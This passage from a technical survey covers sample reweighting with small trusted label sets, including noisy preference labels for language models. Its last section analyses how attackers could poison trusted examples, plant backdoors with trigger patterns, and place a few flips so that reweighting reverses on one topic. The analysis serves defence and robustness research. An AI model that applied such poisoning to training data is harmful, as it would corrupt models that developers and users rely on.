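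They tuned the penalty strengths on the same separate set as the learning rates, so on MNIST the remedy used 400 correct labels, half of them for tuning. The $1/m$ dependence in the bound suggests that adding the 200 tuning images to the trusted set instead would have halved the guaranteed gap without any penalty. The results show that penalties help a developer who already has both sets, but not that tuning a penalty is the best use of the second set.

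### Fewer quantities to learn

Meta-Weight-Net's learned curve is restricted by design, because about 300 parameters set the weights of the whole weak dataset. In the earlier example with ten trusted labels, a wrongly labelled example gained weight by chance 38 per cent of the time. Suppose 100 such examples have similar losses and share one weight. If their chance errors were independent, averaging them would make the error ten times smaller, and the shared weight would move the wrong way less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The real benefit is smaller because the errors all come from the same ten trusted examples, so they are not independent. The restriction also did not prevent Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy from falling late in training, even with 2,000 trusted images.

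The inputs to the weighting function determine which errors it can isolate. A curve that receives only the loss cannot distinguish a wrong label that the model has learned from an easy right one. Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, compute the weight from the input itself, using a second network built like the classifier. This network can learn to give less weight to labels on blurred photographs. However, it receives the photograph without its label, so it must give a right and a wrong label on the same photograph equal weight. It also has far more parameters than Meta-Weight-Net's curve, so it can overfit the trusted set more easily.

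### Objectives that need no labels

Another approach is to give the weights a second goal that does not depend on trusted labels. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *DAC-MR*, from the group behind Meta-Weight-Net, use consistency: a model should give the same answer for an image and for an altered copy of it, such as a shifted or recoloured one. They choose the weights to minimise

$$a\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M f_j^v(\theta^*(w)) \;+\; b\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(A(x))\big).$$

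The first term is the usual trusted-set loss. In the second, $p(x)$ holds the class probabilities that the trained model predicts for input $x$, and $A(x)$ is the altered copy of $x$. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The inputs in $D$ need no labels, so they can come from the weak dataset. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms, and with $a = 0$ the method uses no trusted labels.

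Ordinary consistency training changes the model directly, but here consistency changes only the weights, and a weak example gains weight if training on it makes the model more consistent. This probably works because a network can fit a randomly wrong label only by memorising details of that image, and alterations disturb those details. The method can't detect systematic errors in the same way. If the weak supervisor labels every truck a car, the features that identify trucks survive the alteration, so the model is consistently wrong.

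The theory in *DAC-MR* has the same limitation. It bounds the model's error by its inconsistency, assuming that classes do not overlap and that altered copies link the inputs within each class. Suppose the model is wrong on a minority $V$ of the inputs in a class. Some inputs in $V$ must share an altered copy with inputs outside it. The model gives the two inputs in each such pair different answers, so it is inconsistent on at least one of them, whatever it answers for the shared copy. A large $V$ produces many such conflicts, so a model with few conflicts must have a small $V$.

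The argument holds only if the errors are in the minority. A model that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly consistent and may be wrong on most of them. The theorem in the main text does not rule out such a model, so it needs the further condition that training on the weak labels has already made the model right on most of each class. If the model is wrong on most of a class, then by the same argument, making it consistent removes the remaining right answers.

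Shu and colleagues tested the combined objective in few-shot learning, where a model must learn new classes from one or five labelled images of each. Across twelve comparisons on two benchmarks, consistency raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points with one image per class and 1.2 with five. In nine of the twelve, the gain was larger with one image than with five. This only indirectly supports the idea that consistency helps most when labels are scarce, because these tasks involve many small problems with correct labels and no weak labels to correct.

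The method handles noisy trusted labels by not using them. Shu and colleagues set $a = 0$ in their label-noise experiments and trained Meta-Weight-Net's curve on consistency alone. In almost every case, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was close to that with clean trusted images. Their higher benchmark scores came from a system that also rewrote the weak labels using the model's predictions, so those scores are weaker evidence about consistency itself.

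They also used consistency to estimate the class-by-class error rates, which Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated from trusted labels. On Clothing1M, their method reached 72.8 per cent accuracy without any trusted labels. Three earlier methods that used 50,000 clean images to help estimate the error rates reached 69.9 to 71.5 per cent.

### Consistency in language-model training

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) applied the idea to language models. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer. Qu and colleagues flipped a share of these labels at random and trained the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B. A small network weighted each pair using two numbers that combine the rewards the training method implicitly assigns to the two answers.

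The consistency method translates the prompt into Chinese and back, then checks whether the model still prefers the same answer. It was compared with using clean trusted labels, with the same weighting network for both. GPT-5.1 judged answers to 800 prompts against those of a model with ordinary preference training. The table shows the share of wins and the average weights the consistency method gave to correct and flipped labels.

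| Task and share of labels flipped | Wins, clean trusted labels (%) | Wins, consistency (%) | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 52.8 | 61.6 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.9 | 61.1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 62.6 | 61.1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 58.9 | 65.1 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 73.4 | 74.0 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
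| Dialogue, 40% | 39.0 | 40.6 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so only the two differences at 20 per cent are clearly larger than chance. The difference for summaries also depends on a threshold, because the method counts a pair only if the model prefers one answer with at least a chosen probability. With the threshold at 0.60, the method won 61.6 per cent of comparisons, but it won 54.6 per cent at 0.55 and only 50.9 per cent at 0.70, which is less than with clean labels. Qu and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.60 using these same comparisons, which favours their method.

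As the share of flipped labels approached one half, the average weights of correct and flipped labels moved closer together, and for dialogue they became almost equal. Consistency relies on judgements the model learned from the weak labels, so it helps less as those labels become less informative. Qu and colleagues point out that correct labels are not enough if a small trusted set does not represent the full range of preferences.

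Jain and colleagues add a different label-free term to the trusted-set loss. They run the model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and choose weights that make its predictions on the trusted inputs vary less. This can discourage weights that make the model's predictions uncertain, but a model that has thoroughly learned a systematic error will give the same wrong answer every time.

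### Stopping early

In Bao and colleagues' method, setting every $z_i$ to zero gives all examples equal weight. If the weights start out equal, stopping after a few updates keeps them close to equal, much as a penalty would, but it is hard to know when to stop.

A developer can hold back some trusted labels to check whether accuracy falls late in training. If the model is right 85 per cent of the time, accuracy measured on 100 held-back images has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 on 1,000 images. A test on 100 images would probably reveal the largest of Meta-Weight-Net's late declines, 11.7 points, but could easily miss the smallest, 4.5 points. Using the same images at every epoch partly cancels the error when comparing epochs, but holding labels back leaves fewer for setting the training examples' weights.

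### Replacing the trusted gradient with similarity

Zhang and colleagues address the late loss of signal with a substitute that compares the network's internal representations of weak and trusted examples. It leaves out the factor that shrinks, which is the model's remaining error on the trusted set.

The algorithm takes the output of the network's last hidden layer for every example and subtracts the average over the trusted set. It then multiplies these centred representations together to get a similarity $K_{ij}$ between weak example $i$ and trusted example $j$. Similarities to trusted examples with the same label count in favour of the weak label, and similarities to the others count against it. With $C$ classes and the paper's default coefficients, the score is

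$$d_i = \sum_{j:\,y_j^v = y_i} K_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j:\,y_j^v \ne y_i} K_{ij}.$$

The published method also subtracts the example's average similarity to the second-closest class from every $K_{ij}$. If the trusted set has equal numbers from each class, this subtraction cancels out of the score above, although it matters when the coefficients change during training, as the paper suggests they should. Centring also makes all the similarities for one weak example add up to zero, so the second sum is simply minus the first. The rule then becomes simple: a label gains weight if the example resembles the trusted examples with that label more than it resembles the trusted set as a whole. (The paper prints the weight update with a minus sign, which would do the opposite, but its derivation and results imply a plus.)

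This avoids differentiating through a training step and needs little more than a matrix multiplication. The table below shows its accuracy with 2,000 correctly labelled trusted images, alongside that of Meta-Weight-Net at its best epoch and of FINE, an existing method for selecting examples that was the strongest competitor in most cases.

| Weak labels | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | FINE | Feature similarity |
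|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong at random | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% wrong at random | 85.6 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% swapped with related classes | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong at random | 67.5 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% wrong at random | 58.2 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% swapped with related classes | 53.4 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

The largest gain over Meta-Weight-Net, almost 20 points, came on CIFAR-100 when labels were swapped between related classes, a recurring kind of error that a curve based only on loss handles badly. The method also did well on human mistakes. On CIFAR-100N, which uses labels from human annotators, it reached 64.7 per cent, against 61.2 for the next best method. On Clothing1M it reached 74.2 per cent, against 68.9 for ordinary training.

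These results suggest that similarity is a better signal than loss when there are plenty of correct trusted labels. They do not show how it performs with 200 trusted images or with wrong trusted labels. A wrong trusted label directly affects the score, and its effect does not fade as the model improves. The method also needs a network that already separates the classes, but that network learned its representations from the weak labels.

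### What the penalty shrinks towards

Bao and colleagues' penalty pulls every $z_i$ towards zero, where every weight is one half. Training with equal weights of one half is the same as ordinary training on the weak labels at half the step size. With a stronger penalty, training therefore relies less on the trusted set and more on the weak labels.

The balance condition $\mu z_i = s_i \sigma'(z_i)$ shows the trade-off. Suppose a perfect trusted set gives correct weak labels a constant signal $s$ and wrong ones $-s$. Mislabelling $k$ of $m$ similar trusted examples multiplies these signals by $1-2k/m$, as derived earlier for two classes and an undecided model. Solving for $z_i$ then gives the ratio of a correct label's weight to a wrong one's.

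| Wrong trusted labels, of ten | Weak penalty ($s/\mu = 40$) | Medium penalty ($s/\mu = 4$) | Strong penalty ($s/\mu = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

A strong penalty limits the damage when six of the ten trusted labels are wrong, because it restricts how far the weights can go in the wrong direction, but it also removes most of the benefit when all ten are right. No penalty strength can correct the direction or reverse the last row, because $z_i$ always has the same sign as $s_i$.

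Missing information is a similar problem. Two datasets could have identical inputs, weak labels and trusted labels, with no trusted example resembling a particular kind of input. The weak labels for that kind could be right in one dataset and wrong in the other. Every method described here would compute the same weights for both, apart from random variation in training, so it cannot suit both cases. Consistency and similarity can spread information from labelled inputs to related ones, but only if the network already represents them as related, so the developer has to assume which inputs belong together.

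The best penalty strength depends on how good the trusted set is, and tuning can select the wrong one. If the same annotators label both the trusted set and the tuning set, and make a systematic error in both, weights that follow the error score well on both. Tuning will then tend to select a weak penalty, although a strong one would do less harm.

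## What happens when some trusted labels are wrong by accident?

The damage from mislabels depends on how many there are and where they fall. Mistakes scattered over many classes largely cancel in the average trusted gradient, but mistakes that repeat or happen to fall on the same few inputs do not. With a suitable loss, the scattered mistakes cancel exactly, on average.

### Why scattered errors can cancel

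Ghosh and Lan start with uniform label noise. With probability $\eta$, they replace the true label with a random draw from all $K$ classes. The draw can return the true class, so with ten classes a noise rate of 60 per cent leaves 46 per cent of the labels correct.

Their result applies to any symmetric loss, such as mean absolute error. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction. If the model gives class $c$ probability $u_c$, its mean absolute error on label $c$ is $(1-u_c)$ plus the sum of the other probabilities, or $2(1-u_c)$. Over all $K$ labels, these errors add up to $2(K-1)$, whatever the model predicts.

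Write $\ell(c)$ for the loss on a trusted example if its label is $c$, and let $y$ be the true label. The expected gradient under uniform noise is

$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^K \nabla \ell(c) \;=\; (1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\,\nabla\!\left(\sum_{c=1}^K \ell(c)\right) \;=\; (1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y).$$

The sum in brackets is constant, so its gradient is zero. Averaged over the trusted set, the errors therefore multiply the expected gradient $G$ by $1-\eta$ without changing its direction. Only the trusted-set objective has to be symmetric. The weak labels may contain errors of any kind, and the classifier can still be trained with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label.

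Cross-entropy is not symmetric. Its sum over all labels is smallest when every class has the same probability, so the second term in the proof remains and pulls the model's predictions towards uniform. This is why, in the earlier two-class calculation, one wrong trusted label could cancel nine right ones when the model was 90 per cent confident. With mean absolute error, the gradient in that calculation is $-2p(1-p)x$ for one label and $+2p(1-p)x$ for the other. These are equal in size, so a wrong label cancels exactly one right label, however confident the model is.

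However, the factor $p(1-p)$ also leaves correct trusted labels with little influence on inputs that the model gets confidently wrong, which are the inputs where correction would help most. If the model gives the true label a probability of only 0.01, a correct trusted label produces a gradient of about $0.99x$ under cross-entropy but only $0.02x$ under mean absolute error. Deep networks are also hard to train with mean absolute error. Ghosh and Lan argue that this matters less for Meta-Weight-Net's small weighting network, but the trusted gradient still has to pass through the large classifier.

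The theorem also concerns an average over all the possible placements of the errors. Ghosh and Lan's second theorem, on convergence, assumes that each batch draws new errors. Under that assumption, noise mainly slows learning. At a noise rate of 60 per cent, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.6)^2$, or 6.25, before counting the extra variance. But a real trusted set is labelled only once, so if several errors fall on similar inputs, they remain throughout the run and further training cannot average them away.

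### Why a repeated confusion does not cancel

Suppose instead that annotators mistake class $y$ for one particular other class, $T(y)$, with probability $\eta$. The expected gradient becomes

$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla\ell(y) + \eta\,\nabla\ell(T(y)).$$

The sum over all classes no longer appears, so the symmetry has nothing to remove. If annotators sometimes label trucks as cars, part of the trusted gradient always pushes the model towards answering "car" for a truck. Ghosh and Lan note that averaging over every possible choice of $T$ would bring back the uniform result, but this helps a developer little, because their annotators confuse one particular pair of classes.

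Mean absolute error is still useful here because it is linear in the model's probabilities. If label $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the trusted labels on some kind of input, and the model gives it probability $u_c$, the average loss is $2(1-\sum_c q_c u_c)$. This is smallest when the model gives all its probability to the most common label, whereas cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares. If 30 per cent of trucks are labelled as cars, a model that minimises mean absolute error gives "truck" a probability of 1, while one that minimises cross-entropy gives it 0.7.

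Both losses rank the right answer highest until a wrong label becomes the most common one. This happens above a flip rate of 50 per cent when errors all go to one wrong class, and above 67 per cent when they are split equally between two. On average, uniform errors never make a wrong label more common than the right one.

### A thousand noisy trusted labels

Ghosh and Lan tested this with Meta-Weight-Net and 1,000 trusted images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In the noisy versions, the trusted labels had the same kind of errors, at the same rate, as the weak labels they were supposed to correct. The results are average accuracies over five runs, each with newly drawn errors. The figures for ordinary training come from Shu and colleagues, who used a higher learning rate for Meta-Weight-Net, so the gains over it are approximate.

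| Errors in the labels | Ordinary training | Clean trusted labels, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted labels, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted labels, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 55.1 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
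| CIFAR-10, 20% flipped to two classes | 76.8 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flipped to two classes | 70.8 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% flipped to two classes | 50.9 | 64.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flipped to two classes | 43.0 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

The rows for uniform errors fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-100 at 60 per cent noise, noisy trusted labels lowered the result by 7.5 points under cross-entropy, and switching to mean absolute error recovered all of the loss. The trusted set held about ten images of each class, of which about four had the right label and the other six had labels scattered over 99 classes. The recovery is less surprising given that the right label was nearly always the most common one in each class.

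Mean absolute error with noisy trusted labels even did half a point better than cross-entropy with clean ones. But this comparison changes both the loss and the trusted labels, because the experiments with noisy weak labels do not include mean absolute error with clean trusted labels. That combination might do better still, in which case noise in the trusted labels does hurt performance and the table doesn't show it.

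Noisy trusted labels were also much better than none under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 at 60 per cent, they kept about three-quarters of the gain over ordinary training. Meta-Weight-Net has little to learn from its trusted set, because one curve sets all its weights and, for random errors, it mainly has to learn that the curve should slope downwards.

With class flips, clean trusted labels had no consistent advantage over noisy ones. Noisy labels with cross-entropy did slightly better than clean labels on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Noisy labels with mean absolute error did worst of the three on CIFAR-10 and best, or level with the best, on CIFAR-100. When 30 per cent of labels were wrong and every error in a class went to the same wrong class, mean absolute error reached 88.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.0 for clean labels. Ghosh and Lan acknowledge that their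 theory does not cover flips, and they leave the degree of robustness to flips as an open problem.

### Good accuracy with the wrong weights

Ghosh and Lan also checked whether the weights separated correct weak labels from incorrect ones. They measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher weight than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

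On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of labels flipped to two classes, noisy trusted labels with cross-entropy reached a detection score of at most 0.25 during training. At that score, a wrong label had a higher weight than a correct one about three times in four. Clean trusted labels scored 0.95, and noisy ones with mean absolute error scored 0.97. Yet noisy trusted labels with cross-entropy gave the highest accuracy of the three, at 90.7 per cent.

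The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so it can be very low or very high even when the weights are almost equal and hardly affect training. Ghosh and Lan found something similar for mean absolute error, whose weights lay in a narrow range. They suggest this is why its excellent detection did not produce better accuracy.

The low score may come from the errors that the two sets share. If both sets contain the same errors at the same rate, Ivanova and Ablin's ideal weight, the ratio of trusted to weak frequency, is 1 for every example, right or wrong. Minimizing cross-entropy on the trusted set then doesn't lead the algorithm to remove the wrong labels, and can even lead it to raise their weight. For example, when a fifth of the trusted labels are wrong and the model gives the right class a probability of 0.95, training on wrong weak labels reduces the trusted-set loss by lowering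 that probability. This can only be part of the explanation, because uniform errors should have the same effect, but the score with uniform errors stayed above 0.88.

It is also unclear how much the trusted set contributed to the accuracy. Focal loss, a fixed rule that gives more weight to high-loss examples and uses no trusted labels, reached 86.5 per cent in the same setting, almost ten points above ordinary training. A method can apparently give wrong labels more weight and still reach good accuracy on this benchmark. An ordinary training run with the same learning rate as the noisy versions would show how much of the remaining gain depends on the weights.

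Accuracy was also a poor indicator of detection when the trusted labels were perfect. On CIFAR-100 with 30 per cent of labels flipped to a single class, using clean trusted labels with cross-entropy gave a detection score of 0.51, close to guessing, but an accuracy of 66.8 per cent. A developer who plans to use the weights to find and delete bad labels therefore cannot rely on the final model's accuracy as evidence that the weights distinguish bad labels from good ones.

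### A hundred trusted labels, twenty of them wrong

A smaller trusted set produced a much larger loss. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the weak labels changed at random and a trusted set of 100 images. Accuracy was 91.2 per cent when all 100 trusted labels were correct and 81.8 per cent when 20 of them were wrong, compared with 70.0 per cent for training without correction. The 20 wrong labels therefore removed a little under half of the benefit of correction.

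In Ghosh and Lan's experiments, a larger share of wrong labels did less harm. At a uniform noise rate of 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, about 36 per cent of the trusted labels were wrong, but accuracy under cross-entropy fell by only 1.6 points.

The size of the trusted set probably explains some of the difference. In the earlier example, a wrong weak label's alignment with a trusted example has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two classes and a wrong trusted label reverses the sign of the alignment, a 20 per cent error rate moves the mean to −0.06 and leaves the spread almost unchanged. With 100 trusted labels, the chance that the weak label gains weight then rises from 16 to 27 per cent. With 1,000, it rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

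If a share $e$ of $m$ labels have random errors, the labels give about as reliable a signal as $m(1-2e)^2$ correct ones. With 20 per cent errors, 1,000 trusted labels are equivalent to about 360 correct ones, and 100 to about 36. We do not know whether Meta-Weight-Net would fall to 82 per cent with 36 correct labels, so this is only a plausible explanation of the result.

If Zeng and colleagues kept Meta-Weight-Net's standard cross-entropy objective, the choice of loss function does not explain the gap, since the 1.6-point drop also occurred under cross-entropy. Mean absolute error might have reduced the damage, but with only 100 labels the actual errors can differ much from the even spread that the theorem averages over.

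The difference may also come from when in training each group measured accuracy. With error-free trusted labels and the same share of random noise on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 5.4 points late in training, more than half of the 9.3-point difference. The networks and training schedules may matter too. Zeng and colleagues report a single figure for each condition, without a spread, and elsewhere in the paper they give 71.8 per cent for undefended training with 20 per cent random flips on CIFAR-10. A difference of two points may therefore mean little, though one of nine points is probably real.

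None of these experiments separates the effects of the trusted set's size and purity. Ghosh and Lan always used 1,000 trusted labels and raised the error rate in the trusted and weak labels together, and Zeng and colleagues compared two levels of purity at one size. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to keep the weak labels fixed and vary the number of trusted labels and the share of wrong ones independently.

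Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, come closest to trading the accuracy of trusted labels for a larger number of them. Their main experiments used no hand-checked labels. A statistical model separated the training examples that were probably clean from those that were probably noisy, and the probably clean ones became the trusted set. They report that this notably improved performance, and attribute the improvement to the set being much larger than the usual clean one. On CIFAR-100 with 60 per cent uniform noise, accuracy was 73.6 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent when they applied their faster update to Meta-Weight-Net with clean trusted images.

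Size alone can't explain all of that gap. The two experiments used different networks, and according to Zeng and colleagues, the version without clean labels trains two networks that label data for each other, which takes seven times the computation. The general idea is still reasonable for random errors, because by the formula above, 10,000 labels with 10 per cent wrong are about as useful as 6,400 correct ones. The approach is also not limited to artificial noise. On WebVision, a collection of web images with natural errors, Xu and colleagues reached 79.4 per cent without clean labels, against 74.5 for Meta-Weight-Net.

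### When chance puts the errors on one topic

Random errors can still do concentrated damage if the trusted set covers many topics with only a few labels each. Suppose it contains 100 answers, each marked right or wrong, with five on each of 20 topics. Suppose also that the model is undecided and that topics share no features, so only the five labels on a topic affect the weights there. By the factor $1-2k/m$, one wrong label reduces the signal for its topic to 60 per cent of full strength, and two reduce it to 20 per cent. Three wrong labels reverse the signal, and the algorithm then rewards wrong weak labels throughout that topic.

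If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a topic has three or more errors 0.86 per cent of the time. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 topics is $1-(1-0.0086)^{20}$, or about 16 per cent. The table gives this chance for several error rates, and for a set three times as large, in which a reversal requires at least eight errors out of 15.

| Chance that a label is wrong | A given topic reverses (5 labels) | Some topic reverses (5 labels each) | Some topic reverses (15 labels each) |
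|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 70% | 8% |
| 30% | 16% | 97% | 64% |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, most trusted labels are still correct, but on average about one topic reverses and about four more keep only a fifth of their signal because exactly two of their labels are wrong. Tripling the size of the trusted set nearly removes the risk of reversal at an error rate of 10 per cent, but a substantial risk remains at 30 per cent.

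Under cross-entropy, one wrong label in five is enough to reverse the gradient when the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. This reversal is milder because it stops when that probability falls to 0.8, which still leaves the right answer ahead. With mean absolute error, it takes three wrong labels in five to reverse the gradient, however confident the model is, but the gradient then pushes the model towards full certainty in the wrong answer.

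Meta-Weight-Net is partly protected from such accidents because its single curve pools the trusted labels from every topic. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 30 per cent of labels flipped to a single class, there were about ten trusted images per class, so chance alone should have given around five of the 100 classes six or more wrong trusted labels. Accuracy with noisy trusted labels and cross-entropy was still 66.4 per cent, close to the 66.8 per cent with clean ones.

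Methods that give each example its own free weight lack this protection and are exposed to local reversals. Ghosh and Lan tested Meta-Weight-Net, as did Zeng and colleagues, so their results may understate how much scattered mislabels harm methods with free weights.

### Errors shared with the weak supervisor

More trusted labels help against random errors, because independent mistakes rarely form a majority, but not against a systematic error that the trusted annotators share with the weak supervisor. They could share one if both follow the same faulty guideline, or if the annotators see the weak label before they decide. A trusted set chosen by a method like Xu and colleagues' could also contain the weak supervisor's systematic error, because wrong labels look clean once the model has learned the error behind them.

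The update rule that Zhang and colleagues derive compares weak labels with trusted labels, not with the true answers. So if all the trusted labels on a topic are wrong, the rule moves the weights of wrong weak labels on that topic to one and the weights of correct ones to zero.

Suppose the weak supervisor is wrong on 40 per cent of the examples in a topic, and nothing in the input predicts which ones. Ordinary training, stopped before the network memorises individual labels, learns the majority answer, which is right. If we then add five trusted labels that all contain the weak supervisor's error, reweighting removes the 60 per cent of weak labels that were right and trains on the 40 per cent that were wrong, so the model becomes wrong on the whole topic.

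Ivanova and Ablin's ratio gives the ideal weights under partial sharing. If the share of wrong labels on the topic is $e_w$ in the weak data and $e_v$ in the trusted data, the ideal weight is $e_v/e_w$ for a wrong label and $(1-e_v)/(1-e_w)$ for a right one. The table applies these formulas to the topic above, where $e_w$ is 0.4.

| Share of trusted labels wrong on the topic | Weight of a right weak label | Weight of a wrong weak label |
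|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.50 |

After this weighting, wrong labels make up exactly the share $e_v$ of the total weight, so the trusted annotators' error rate on the topic has replaced the weak supervisor's. Correction therefore helps only on topics where the trusted labels are more accurate than the weak ones, which a high average accuracy over all topics does not guarantee. The one-step alignment rule changes more abruptly than the exact solution. With an undecided model and two classes, it switches from favoring correct labels to favoring wrong ones when $e_v$ passes one half.

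A symmetric loss cannot stop a model from learning a wrong answer when most of the labels on a topic give that answer, because its guarantee depends on errors being spread evenly over the classes. In that case, mean absolute error, which is a symmetric loss, is smallest for a model that always gives the wrong answer on that topic.

The trusted-set loss cannot reveal the problem either, because it falls whether the model is learning the shared error or the truth. Extra labels held back from the same annotators are misleading in the same way. Suppose the topic above is one of 20 equally common ones and the trusted labels on the other 19 are correct. Correction turns the model's answers on this topic from all right to all wrong, but when they are scored against the trusted labels, they appear to go from all wrong to all right. If nothing changes on the other topics, accuracy measured on the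 trusted labels rises by five percentage points while true accuracy falls by five.

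## What can an adversary do by controlling a few trusted examples?

An adversary can pick the trusted examples whose alteration does the most harm, whereas accidental mislabels occur at random. A tampered set that is 97 per cent correct can therefore give worse guidance than a set with far more accidental errors.

### Who could alter the set, and why?

Several people may handle a trusted example before the algorithm uses it. An annotator can enter a wrong label, and a vendor can change labelled data before selling it. A website owner can replace an image that the trusted set links to, and an employee can edit the finished file. Developers also use models to draft or check labels, so someone who tampers with one of these models can influence the labels without editing the set.

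Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the label, the input or both. An annotator usually controls only the label and a website owner only the input, while an insider may control both.

Attackers also have different goals. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes attacks that raise a model's error overall from attacks on particular examples or groups. A common targeted attack is the backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. A backdoor is harder to detect from accuracy than general damage is, because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) showed that one network can learn several backdoors at once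 with little loss of normal accuracy.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and all the clean data, because security that depends on secrecy is unreliable. The same assumption holds for most of the examples below.

### How far one trusted label reaches

With $N$ equally weighted weak examples, each contributes about $1/N$ of the training gradient. Each of $m$ trusted examples contributes about $1/m$ of the trusted gradient $G$, which sets the weights of all $N$ weak examples. With 50,000 weak examples and 100 trusted ones, a trusted example's share of $G$ is 500 times a weak example's share of the training gradient.

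The ratio overstates the attacker's power, because trusted labels affect the model only by changing the weights on the weak labels. Reweighting can favour some of the weak supervisor's answers over others, but it can't add an answer that no weak label gives. If every weak label on a topic is right, an attacker who reverses the signal there can remove the topic from training but can't teach the model a wrong answer. The attacker has the most power on topics where the weak supervisor is often wrong, which are also the topics where the developer most needs the trusted set.

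In the earlier example, the trusted set has 100 answers, five on each of 20 unrelated topics, the method gives each weak example a free weight, and the model is still undecided. An attacker who flips three labels on one topic is certain to reverse the signal there, although 97 per cent of the trusted labels stay correct. Three errors placed at random would all land on the same topic only about once in 800 times. Flipping all five labels would bring the reversed signal to full strength and still leave the set 95 per cent correct.

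An adversary who wants to cause general damage must flip far more labels. Reversing all 20 topics would take at least 60 flipped labels, which even a casual check should reveal. Reversing one topic lowers overall accuracy by at most five percentage points if the topics are equally common, and a developer could easily attribute that drop to the topic being hard.

The same attack would have little effect on Meta-Weight-Net's single curve. If every trusted example pulls the curve in the same direction, flipping three labels reduces the combined pull to 94 per cent of its strength but does not reverse its direction.

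### What happens when attackers reach the reference

No published experiment appears to let an adversary choose which trusted labels to alter in a reweighting method. Zeng and colleagues' test of Meta-Weight-Net used random mislabels. *FR-Train* (2020) tests Ren and colleagues' method against an attacker who changed 10 per cent of the large training set but left the trusted set clean. Accuracy fell drastically when the trusted set was 0.1 per cent the size of the training data. The evidence on poisoned trusted sets therefore comes from related methods.

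Steinhardt and colleagues compared a clean reference with one that the attacker could influence. Their defence deletes training points that lie too far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest, in this case to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When the defence used the true class averages, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4 per cent, even with poisoned points equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, and they could guarantee an error of at most about 7 per cent. When the defence calculated the averages from the poisoned data, the error reached 40 per cent.

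That attack needed a lot of poisoned data, because the reference was an average over the whole dataset. With 5 per cent or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee good results. A clean reference was not always enough either. On film reviews, 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent even though the defence knew the true averages. This happened because the text had many irrelevant features that an attacker could use to hide the poisoned data.

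Label propagation comes closer to the small trusted set. It starts with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and spreads the known labels to similar inputs. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, write the inferred labels as

$$y_u = K y_l,$$

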